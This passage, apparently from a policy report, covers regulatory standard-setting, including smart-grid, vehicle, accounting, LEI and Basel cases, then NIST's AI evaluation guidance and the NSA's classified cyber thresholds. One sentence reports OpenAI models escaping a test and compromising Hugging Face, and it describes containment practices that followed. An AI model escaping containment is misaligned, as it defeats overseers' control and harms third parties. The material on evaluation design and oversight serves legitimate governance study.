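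The standards were hardly controversial. *Smart Regulation and Federalism for the Smart Grid* (Eisen, 2013) reports that large utilities already used them and that one utility executive called them among the most mature in the industry. But at two conferences and in written comments, almost everyone opposed making them compulsory. Critics said that NIST had submitted them before its own procedures were complete, and that nobody had reviewed their security against hackers thoroughly enough.

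Utilities also complained that they had too few votes on NIST's panel, where a standard needed 75% support. Eisen puts the utilities' share of the members at about 10%. NIST counted about 95 utilities among 555 participating organisations, or 17%, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Declines Rulemaking, Tosses Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Back to NIST*. On either figure, the panel could have approved a standard that every utility opposed, even though utilities would have had to install much of the equipment.

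On 19 July 2011, FERC found insufficient consensus and declined to start making rules (*Order on Smart Grid Interoperability Standards*, 2011). It encouraged companies to keep working through NIST's process. NIST had suggested that FERC could recommend NIST's framework without making particular standards compulsory.

Eisen thinks FERC was right, because the panel could change its procedures faster than a regulator could, and states could adopt the standards without feeling that the federal government had forced them to. He points to the panel's work on a common format for energy-use data, which helped utilities offer customers a "Green Button" to view their own consumption. The Green Button is useful, but modest compared with a redesigned national grid.

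FERC may also have imposed the reliability standards but not these because the two address different kinds of problem. Exchanging data is mainly a coordination problem, as with the charging plugs, so utilities should need little compulsion to use a common format. Security against hackers is different, since a weak system at one utility can endanger others. Some experts had asked for a compulsory security supplement, but FERC told them to take such concerns to NIST's panel.

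### Fuel consumption tests

Governments limit the fuel consumption of new cars to save oil and reduce carbon dioxide emissions, which are proportional to the fuel burned. The six largest car markets all had such limits by 2017, according to *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.

In Europe, public authorities wrote the test method themselves. In the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes and followed a fixed pattern of speeds over a simulated 11 km. The fixed pattern made results comparable, but every manufacturer knew it in advance.

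The car stood still for about a quarter of the test, so a system that switches off the engine at red lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than it would on a motorway. Manufacturers could also choose the test laboratory and prepare the car in ways that few owners would. Such optimisation could stay within the rules, unlike Volkswagen's software for diesel engines, which detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran.

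The gap between official and real fuel consumption grew for years. ICCT (2016) estimated that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. A later edition with more data, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), put the gap at about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, almost the same as in 2016. The editions used different data, so the lower figure for 2017 does not by itself show that the gap narrowed after 2015.

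Average official emissions fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*. Adding the gap between official and real-world emissions gives about 184 grams on the road in 2001 (170 × 1.08) and 165 in 2017 (119 × 1.39). Emissions therefore fell by 51 grams in the laboratory but only by about 18 on the road, so nearly two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

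Manufacturers' preparation for the test explains only part of the gap. No laboratory test can match everyone's driving, and the review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* lists driving style, traffic, wind, rain and hills among the other causes. It estimates that leeway in the certification procedure contributed between 10 and 20%. But driving style and weather are unlikely to have changed enough to make the gap more than four times as large. The gap more than doubled between 2009, when the EU adopted binding emission limits for new cars, and 2015. The timing suggests that manufacturers worked harder on the test result once more money depended on it.

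Europe then replaced the test with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. Its driving cycle is longer and faster, with less time at a standstill. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT's researchers expected the WLTP to cut the gap roughly in half, but they warned that it had loopholes of its own and that the gap could grow again. They also wanted tests on public roads.

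The United States had relied more than Europe on independent checks of cars already on the road. Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* quotes the ICCT researcher Uwe Tietge, who thought this explained why the fuel consumption gap had grown much less there. The argument makes sense, because a manufacturer gains little from preparing one car perfectly if someone else later tests a customer's car, though other differences between the two markets may have contributed.

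### A private board for accounting rules

Investors can compare two companies only if both measure profits and debts the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has the legal power to set accounting rules for listed companies, but it has left most of this work to private organisations. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, was founded in 1973, and that December the SEC recognised its standards as authoritative. Büthe and Mattli credit this strong central body with giving Americans an advantage in international accounting.

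The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 put the arrangement under pressure. Enron had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. Under the guidance at the time, a company could leave a partnership out of its accounts if independent investors controlled it and had supplied capital worth at least 3% of its assets. With such a precise limit, compliance is easy to check, but companies also know the minimum they have to do.

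In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress left the drafting of accounting standards to a private body rather than moving it to the SEC, but it set conditions that the body had to meet and changed how it was funded. The Financial Accounting Standards Board had depended partly on voluntary contributions, including from the companies and accounting firms that used its standards. The act required listed companies to pay an annual fee, which the SEC described as "an independent, stable source of funding". The SEC reviews the fee, which may not exceed the board's recoverable expenses.

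On 25 April 2003 the SEC (2003) confirmed that the board met the new conditions and that its standards were still "generally accepted" for the purposes of American securities law. The SEC expected the board to finish projects faster, stay objective, and weigh the benefits of each standard against its costs. It acknowledged that the board needed independence but kept the right to write its own accounting principles or recognise other private bodies, so the board has to take the SEC's views into account.

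SEC staff also studied whether the accounting rules relied too much on precise limits. They recommended standards that state their objective clearly, give enough detail for accountants to apply them consistently, and seldom allow exceptions, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC*. This is a compromise, because a broad objective makes it harder for a company to follow the wording of a standard while defeating its purpose, but leaves more to the judgement of auditors, whom the company pays.

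### The legal entity identifier

The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation that takes part in financial transactions. Suppose a bank's lending department has lent $40 million to "Acme Group", its bond desk holds $35 million of debt from "Acme Holdings", and its derivatives desk is owed $50 million by "ATL". If all three are parts of one company, the bank could lose $125 million if that company fails. A manager who has set a limit of $100 million may not notice until then that the bank has exceeded it. With a common system of codes and a record of who owns whom, a computer can add up the three sums.

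The Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury office, traces the problems caused by the lack of such a code back to the failure of the bank Continental Illinois in 1984. They recurred during the 2008 crisis, when Lehman Brothers collapsed and neither financial firms nor regulators could accurately assess who was exposed to troubled companies, according to the office's *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012).

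The industry had tried many times to agree on a code and failed, even though it would have saved money. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, reported to the G20 group of governments that firms were paying for tailor-made systems to match one another's records (FSB 2012). A bank that replaced its own codes would have had to pay at once, but would have gained little until most other firms had switched too. Part of the benefit would also have gone to the public, because regulators can wind up a failing bank more easily if they know what it owes and to whom. This combination of coordination and public goods problems may be why private talks had not been enough.

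US regulators asked for a code to identify participants in derivatives markets, which they were starting to regulate more closely. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The G20's leaders backed a worldwide code in 2011, according to The OTC Space's *Comments on the FSB’s Recent Report on the Global Legal Entity Identifier*. They accepted the FSB's plan in June 2012. Finextra's *FSB sets out LEI scope and timetable* reports that the plan had 35 recommendations and three levels of organisation. A committee of regulators supervises the system, a central unit runs it, and local organisations issue the codes.

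ISO published the code's format as a standard in 2012, so governments did not have to invent it. In June 2014 the FSB created a foundation to serve as the central unit. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) says the data attached to each code should answer two questions, "Who is who?" and "Who owns whom?" The second is harder because ownership changes. For example, more than 40 banks merged over about 30 years to form Bank of America.

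The Office of Financial Research later considered the collective action problem solved for derivatives, and described the code's spread to private funds and insurance holdings. Regulators could solve the problem because they had the power to require the code in trade reports. A firm that wanted to keep trading then had to get a code, whether or not its competitors had one.

### Banks' internal risk models

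Banks have to finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses when borrowers fail to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 1974, agrees on international standards for how much capital banks need. Countries then write these standards into their own laws.

The capital a bank must hold depends on the risk of its loans. Supervisors assign each loan a "risk weight" and multiply the loan's size by that weight. The bank must hold capital of at least 8% of the sum of these weighted amounts, before various additions. A €100 million loan with a weight of 100% therefore requires €8 million of capital, and one with a weight of 50% requires €4 million.

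The simplest method is for the committee to fix a standard weight for each class of borrower. But a standard weight treats strong and weak companies in the same class alike, so a bank may prefer to lend to the weak ones, which pay more interest. From 1996 the committee let banks use their own models for trading risks, and the Basel II rules of 2004 did the same for loans. Under Basel II, a bank with its supervisor's permission could estimate how likely its borrowers were to default and put that estimate, the most important input, into a formula written by the committee. The committee also kept control of the 8% threshold.

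The table applies the 2004 formula to a bank with €100 million of loans to medium-risk companies. It assumes that the loans run for two and a half years and that the bank loses 45% of any loan that defaults. The last column adds a later limit, the "output floor", and assumes a standard weight of 100%.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required by the model | Capital required with the floor at 72.5% |
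|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million | €5.8 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million | €5.8 million |

A bank that halves its estimate of its borrowers' annual default rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the capital it needs by about a quarter. The supervisor may find it hard to prove that the lower estimate is wrong. If the bank has 200 borrowers and the true rate is 1%, it should expect two defaults a year. But if defaults are independent, there is a 40% chance of one or none, which would also fit an estimate of 0.5%. In practice defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a bank can have several good years in a row and sincerely believe its borrowers are safer than they are.

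The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, acknowledges both problems in its summary of the later reforms. It says that internal models should measure risk more accurately than standard weights, but that banks have an incentive to minimise the weights when their own models set the requirement. Some assets also default too rarely to model reliably. Banks' results varied so much, without good reason, that their capital was hard to compare.

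After the 2008 crisis, the committee first required banks to hold more and better capital. A second set of reforms, completed in December 2017, limits the estimates that banks may put into their own models and bans internal models altogether for some assets. It also introduces the output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure the standard weights would give.

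The floor protects against models that are too optimistic, but it loses some of the models' accuracy. In the table, a bank that estimates a 0.25% chance of default needs as much capital as one that estimates 0.5%, even if both estimates are correct. The first bank therefore loses part of its reward for choosing safer borrowers. According to Deloitte, American and European regulators disagreed over how far to trust the banks' models. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that the argument over the level of the floor delayed the agreement by a year.

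Putting the reforms into law has taken longer still. The committee first planned for them to start in January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Clifford Chance's *What are the Basel 3.1 reforms?*. The EU chose 2025, with a floor of 50% in the first year, rising to 72.5% by 2030, according to Burness Paull's *Reforms of EU banking rules*. At 50%, even the bank with the lowest estimate in the table would need hardly more capital than under its own model.

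## Evaluation guidance from the US standards institute

NIST, the US standards institute, can publish methods for testing AI models and can test the models that developers hand over, but it cannot make anyone use its methods or act on the results. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can refuse to let a bank use its own risk model.

### Three names in three years

NIST's work on AI tests grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Under the order, NIST's tasks included producing guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and guidelines for "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Within days the government announced a US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST. In July 2024 NIST published a draft, AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. A second draft followed in January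 2025, with comments due by 15 March, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and changed its mandate. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes the centre as the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House charged NIST with leading "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models".

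The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The centre has lost influence to the security agencies under Executive Order 14409.

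NIST wrote AI 800-1 to help developers reduce a risk. Its 2026 documents are mostly about measurement, a narrower task and an easier one for an agency without regulatory powers. NIST says that people who evaluate AI systems often do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurements are valid.

### From draft to guidance

NIST staff publish an "initial public draft" and invite comments, usually for two or three months. They then revise the text and either finalize it or publish another draft, as they did with AI 800-1. For AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks, CAISI accepted emailed comments in any form, from lists of points to marked-up copies.

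Technical specialists and critics of developers both commented on the draft guidance. Researchers at Princeton asked for more attention to reliability. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil rights organisations praised the effort and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it.

It is harder to find out what NIST does with such advice. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although it warned that they might be subject to disclosure. For a later draft, NIST (2026) told commenters that it might release their comments and that its staff might use AI to summarise them. After the Dual_EC affair, NIST had promised to publish formal comments on its cipher standards and a response to each. If it made the same promise for its AI guidance, outsiders could more easily judge who had influenced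 that guidance.

Under OMB's definition, a document written this way is not a voluntary consensus standard. Anyone may comment, but nobody outside NIST votes on the text. If a private committee finished a suitable standard on the same subject, the 1995 Act would push federal agencies towards using the committee's version.

NIST seems to want standards committees to build on its AI testing work. A 2026 report published by NIST refers to the US "private sector-led approach" to standards and lists test methods among the subjects where AI standards are urgently needed. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that standards committees can take over and develop. In 2025 it released an outline for one on AI testing and said it should fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards.

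### AI 800-2: how to run a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is automated if a computer can run and score it, as with the 40 practice machines in the earlier hacking test. AI 800-2, which CAISI released on 30 January 2026, covers only automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* identifies the main audience as technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators.

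Benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. They work less well when the right answer is a matter of taste, or when a person takes part in the task. The draft's advice follows the order in which an evaluator would work:

1. Define the objective and choose a benchmark. Evaluators should write down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also record whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only stands in for it. A written quiz about viruses, for example, is a stand-in for skill in a laboratory.
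2. Design and run the test. Evaluators have to balance comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and the need to get the best performance out of the model. They should document their settings, keep track of results and look for bugs in the test itself.
3. Analyse and report. Evaluators should give a margin of uncertainty, consider publishing results for single questions as well as the total, and claim no more than the test supports.

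Internet access is one of the more important settings in an evaluation. A model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there, in which case its score measures how well it searches. Cutting the connection prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 sets out vocabulary and good practices but specifies hardly any of the values that determine a score. It sets no threshold, and it leaves the choice of benchmark, prompts and tools to the evaluator. The evaluator also chooses the number of attempts per question, weighing cost against uncertainty. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the guidance and test the same model, yet one could report that it broke into 4 machines and the other 26. The guidance would still help, because a reader could see that one laboratory had allowed a single attempt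 and the other ten.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST concentrates on what a model can do and says too little about how reliably it does it. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually giving each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. A model often succeeded at a task once and failed it the next time under the same conditions. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators deliberately vary the wording of tasks.

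How much reliability matters depends on who uses the model. A hospital needs a model to work every time, but a criminal who can try a hundred times needs it to work only once, so an unreliable model may still be dangerous. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that the draft already mentions measuring best- or worst-case behaviour in high-stakes assessments. That passage is probably more important for tests of dangerous capabilities than a general requirement for reliability, though repeated runs would serve both purposes.

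### AI 800-3: what a score of 80% means

Suppose a model answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly, for a score of 80%. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's February 2026 summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities this score could refer to. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well the model does on these 200 questions, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which these might have come.

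For the second quantity, the usual calculation treats the 200 questions as a random sample:

- The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points.
- A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 5.5 points.
- The model's generalized accuracy is therefore likely to lie between about 74.5% and 85.5%.

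If a rule restricted any model whose accuracy on such questions reaches 82%, the test could not show whether this model meets that threshold. If the score stayed at 80%, the tester would need about 1,540 questions for the interval to exclude 82%.

A rule could restrict every model unless its whole interval lies below 82%, which would restrict this one, or it could restrict only models whose whole interval lies above 82%, which would not. The choice determines whether the developer or the public bears the risk created by the uncertainty. Statistical analysis cannot settle that choice, and NIST does not make it in AI 800-3. The document provides formulas and lets evaluators choose the kind of accuracy that suits their purpose, provided they state which one they used.

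The simple interval can also overstate uncertainty, an error NIST warns about. If the model gives the same answers every time, its accuracy on the 200 questions is exactly 80%, and an 11-point interval makes that figure look much less certain. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Extra attempts help with some models but not others. The table gives the interval for generalized accuracy for two imaginary models that both score 80%. It assumes that the average stays at 80% and that attempts are independent.

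| How the model fails | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same 40 questions | 74.5% to 85.5% | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| At random, with an 80% chance of success on every question | 74.5% to 85.5% | 78.2% to 81.8% |

An evaluator learns nothing new about the first model by repeating the test, because its result depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. For the second model, ten attempts are just enough to place it below the 82% threshold. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much comes from inconsistent answers to the same question.

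NIST proposes generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for this. Other sciences have long used these, but few AI evaluators do. In the simplest version, each model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 35% chance for one of difficulty 2. The approach is "mixed" because it estimates each model's ability as a fixed number but treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population.

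NIST applied the method to 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were about the same as with simple averages, but had narrower intervals. The method also showed which questions were hard for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was harder for the models than physics or biology, and the question writers' own difficulty labels did little to predict which questions the models would get wrong. When even the best models miss a question that looks easy, the answer key may be wrong and is worth checking.

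Separating the two kinds of variation also revealed a difference between tasks that the average scores hid. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. They were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

Mixed models give narrower intervals than simple averages do, but they rest on more assumptions. NIST says that evaluators can check some of these against the data. The assumption that the questions resemble a random sample is hard to check with any method. Benchmark writers pick questions because they are clever or hard to look up, and nobody has a list of all the ways to attack a computer from which to draw a random sample of 200. For dangerous capabilities, then, even a correctly calculated interval is likely to understate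 the uncertainty.

### SP 2400-801: how much a model helps

Neither document covers tests in which people take part. But to learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon, an evaluator has to know what that person could have done without it. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing bodies, defines human uplift studies as measuring whether an AI system meaningfully improves a user's ability to carry out tasks, compared with a status quo. Its July 2026 paper also refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 for tests of AI agents, so the draft had some influence abroad before it was final.

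NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) on 24 November 2026, with comments due by 22 February 2027. The draft is not final guidance, and even a final version would describe how to measure uplift rather than limit how much is acceptable.

A hypothetical study shows why evaluators want guidance. One hundred volunteers try a harmless laboratory task using ordinary web search, and 10 succeed. Another hundred try it with an AI model, and 16 succeed. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the model may not have helped at all, or it may have more than doubled the success rate.

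More volunteers would narrow the interval, but a study with real people and laboratory time is much more expensive than an automated benchmark. The designers also have to choose whom to recruit, since students may gain a lot from a model that teaches a trained biologist nothing. The harmless task has to resemble the dangerous one closely enough for the result to carry over, and nobody can verify that directly without doing something dangerous. Medical researchers face similar problems in drug trials and have long had agreed checklists for reporting trials. A similar checklist would let readers compare uplift studies, even if experts still disagreed about how much uplift is too much.

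### Secret test data

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training. Suppose a model can answer 75% of unseen questions of some type, but 40 of the benchmark's 200 questions have leaked and it has memorised the answers. It gets all 40 leaked questions right and 120 of the other 160, so it scores 80%. None of the calculations in AI 800-3 would detect the inflated score from the score alone.

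In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes AITE as offering exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST thus provides a task set as well as advice on how to choose one.

AITE begins with image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text, in three fields including quantum science (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). So far it does not test for dangerous capabilities, and a good result is little evidence of whether a model could break into a power company. The same arrangement would suit safety tests, however, where secrecy has a second advantage, because a published set of tasks on making pathogens could itself be a guide to making them.

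According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the launch came soon after reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA later issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov.

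In August NIST had also published a draft of AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon Framework", for organisations that want to design their own tests. NIST took comments until 6 October, and the framework has four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The organisation first states its objectives, then builds the tests, runs them and interprets the evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies not to treat the framework as something an AI system can pass. That is sensible, since each organisation chooses its own objectives, and a company could choose ones it was already sure to meet.

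### Agreements with developers

The centre also tests models itself. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

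Edwards reports that developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI thus both writes guidance and evaluates models, as the NSA's centre both wrote the Orange Book and evaluated products against it. This dual role is less worrying in CAISI's case, because companies do not need a grade from its evaluators to sell their products. It also has an advantage, since CAISI could draw on its experience of testing real models when writing AI 800-2. The agreements give CAISI access, but they do not oblige a developer to delay a release because of what the evaluators find.

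### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST's guidance can become mandatory without any change in NIST's powers. One example is SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, both require contractors to implement it.

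Another catalogue, SP 800-172, covers sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers. It does not bind contractors by itself, but the Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense) requires 24 of its controls for the highest level of its cybersecurity certification. NIST finished a new edition in May 2026, adding 80 controls and withdrawing 12, but the certification will keep using the February 2021 edition until the department makes new rules, as Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* explains. An AI benchmark would be out of date after a five-year gap.

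AI 800-2 could take the same route. NIST expects buyers to use evaluation reports, and CAISI is already working with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, on ways to evaluate AI. If an agency wrote AI 800-2 into a contract, the supplier would have to define its objectives, document its settings and report uncertainty. It would not have to reach a particular score unless the agency added its own threshold.

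### Whose standards will auditors apply?

Audits are another possible route. An auditor checks a company against written criteria, and if those criteria are vague, the audit shows little. Laws and agreements that call for audits therefore give considerable power to whoever writes the criteria.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have submitted a plan for assessing risk, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits. The private organisations would have written the standards, and the attorney general would have decided whose were good enough. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct.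 That might have kept out dishonest auditors, but the others would still have needed standards to audit against.

Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 adds a national commitment to outside auditing. President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

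An auditor in Illinois or under the accord could use AI 800-2 to check whether a company had run its benchmarks competently, and AI 800-3 to check its calculations. NIST's guidance does not set a threshold for acceptable results, so the auditor would need one from a legislature or regulator, a private standards body, or the company's own safety policy. In the last case the audit would show only that the company had followed its own policy. Financial auditors can judge listed American companies against accounting standards from one board that the SEC recognises. AI auditors have no comparable board, and NIST has not tried to become one.

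### Money, access and persuasion

Critics of the centre often point to its budget. In March 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer announced $10 million for the new safety institute, far less than a leading developer spends on training a single model. A small staff cannot test every important model thoroughly and also keep its guidance up to date. One reply is that writing a method costs much less than applying it, and others can do the applying. The centre has also completed more than 40 evaluations in less than three years, whereas the Orange Book's evaluators needed eight years for 24. This comparison somewhat overstates CAISI's productivity, because the older evaluations examined the whole design of a system. Leaving the testing to others works only if there are enough qualified outside evaluators and they have access to the models.

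Access is the more serious problem. The centre sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them, so an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access. Defenders of the agreements can answer that without them the government would see those models only after their release, and with the safeguards on. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, including free expertise and, in some cases, the hope of government contracts. These are decent reasons to have agreements, but they do not make the evaluators independent. A legal right to test models before release would do more to make them independent, but NIST does not have the power to create that right.

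Because the guidance is voluntary, NIST can revise it without a formal rule-making, and companies may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them. Where evaluators mainly lack a common vocabulary or a correct formula, most will adopt a good one without being required to. Voluntary guidance is less likely to be enough for tests that cost the developer money and mostly protect other people. In the earlier example, a thorough test cost the developer 4 and was worth only 1 to it. If good guidance cut the cost to 3, the developer would still lose 2 by running the test, so it would need some other reason to run it.

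## Classified benchmarks and thresholds set by US security agencies

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA set a threshold for the hacking ability of AI models. Few people may see the threshold, and the test used to set it is also secret. NIST, by contrast, publishes its guidance on AI tests and leaves the thresholds to others.

Before Trump signed the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, disagreed over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports. The signed version asks companies for up to 30 days of voluntary testing.

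### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting others in the Department of War, as well as the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. Neither NIST nor the Treasury is on this second list.

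The order is not quite clear about what the director determines. Grammatically, the director determines the threshold, but IAPS, an AI policy research organisation, takes the clause to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The order gives that decision to nobody else, so the director probably both sets the threshold and decides which models are covered.

Clause (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

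1. ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
3. help choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September.

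Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits only section 3, not any powers the government has under other laws. A later section states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had mislabelled its model would have to sue under another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also provides no new money. The report warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

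### Who holds the four roles

| Role | Who holds it under section 3 | Goals the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Financial stability (Treasury), defence (NSA), energy supply and other infrastructure (CISA) |
| Running the test | Not stated, though the NSA has taken a leading part | Defence |
| Setting the threshold | The NSA's director | Defence |
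| Enforcing | Nobody | None |

CISA only roughly matches energy supply, because it helps protect many kinds of infrastructure, and section 3 does not name the Department of Energy. The Commerce Department, which is responsible for industrial advantage, has only an advisory role. The three lead agencies are not fully equal, although CNAS (2026), a security think tank, called their shared leadership a "three-headed hydra". For example, the Treasury can ask for tasks that resemble an attack on a bank, but the director need not consult it about how many of those tasks a model must complete to be covered.

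### The release restrictions of June 2026

The government soon took on the enforcing role. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

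Officials imposed the controls seven weeks before the deadline for the classified threshold, so they do not appear to have been applying a finished standard. NIST's centre, then called CAISI, seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reported that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It also reported that the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

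Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the government. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company sought to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Officials may have restricted the models because they were dangerous, because of the dispute, or both. The delay of an OpenAI model suggests that the dispute was not the only reason. Outsiders could have judged this better if the government had published a threshold and the models' scores.

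The restrictions also affected the government's own testers. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

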